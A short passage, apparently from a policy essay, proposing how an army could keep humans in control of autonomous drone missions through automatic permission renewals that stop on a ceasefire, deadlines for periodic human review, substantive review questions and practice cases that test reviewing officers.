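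The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* recommends planned points for human intervention and compulsory reviews to counter this. An army could do this by separating the two purposes of a renewal. Software at headquarters would send the frequent messages that prove contact, and would stop sending them as soon as anyone recorded a ceasefire or other tightening of the rules. A human would review the mission less often, perhaps once an hour for each group of drones.

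This arrangement fails if nobody enters the ceasefire into the software, because the software would keep renewing the old permission. The automatic messages should therefore stop if the human review isn't completed by a deadline. The review should also require more than a click. For example, the software could require the officer to enter the number of the latest order and state whether civilians or friendly troops have moved into the area.

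Headquarters could occasionally test the reviewing officers with a practice case that they should refuse and that isn't connected to a real weapon. If an officer approves it, someone else should review the permissions under that officer's control.
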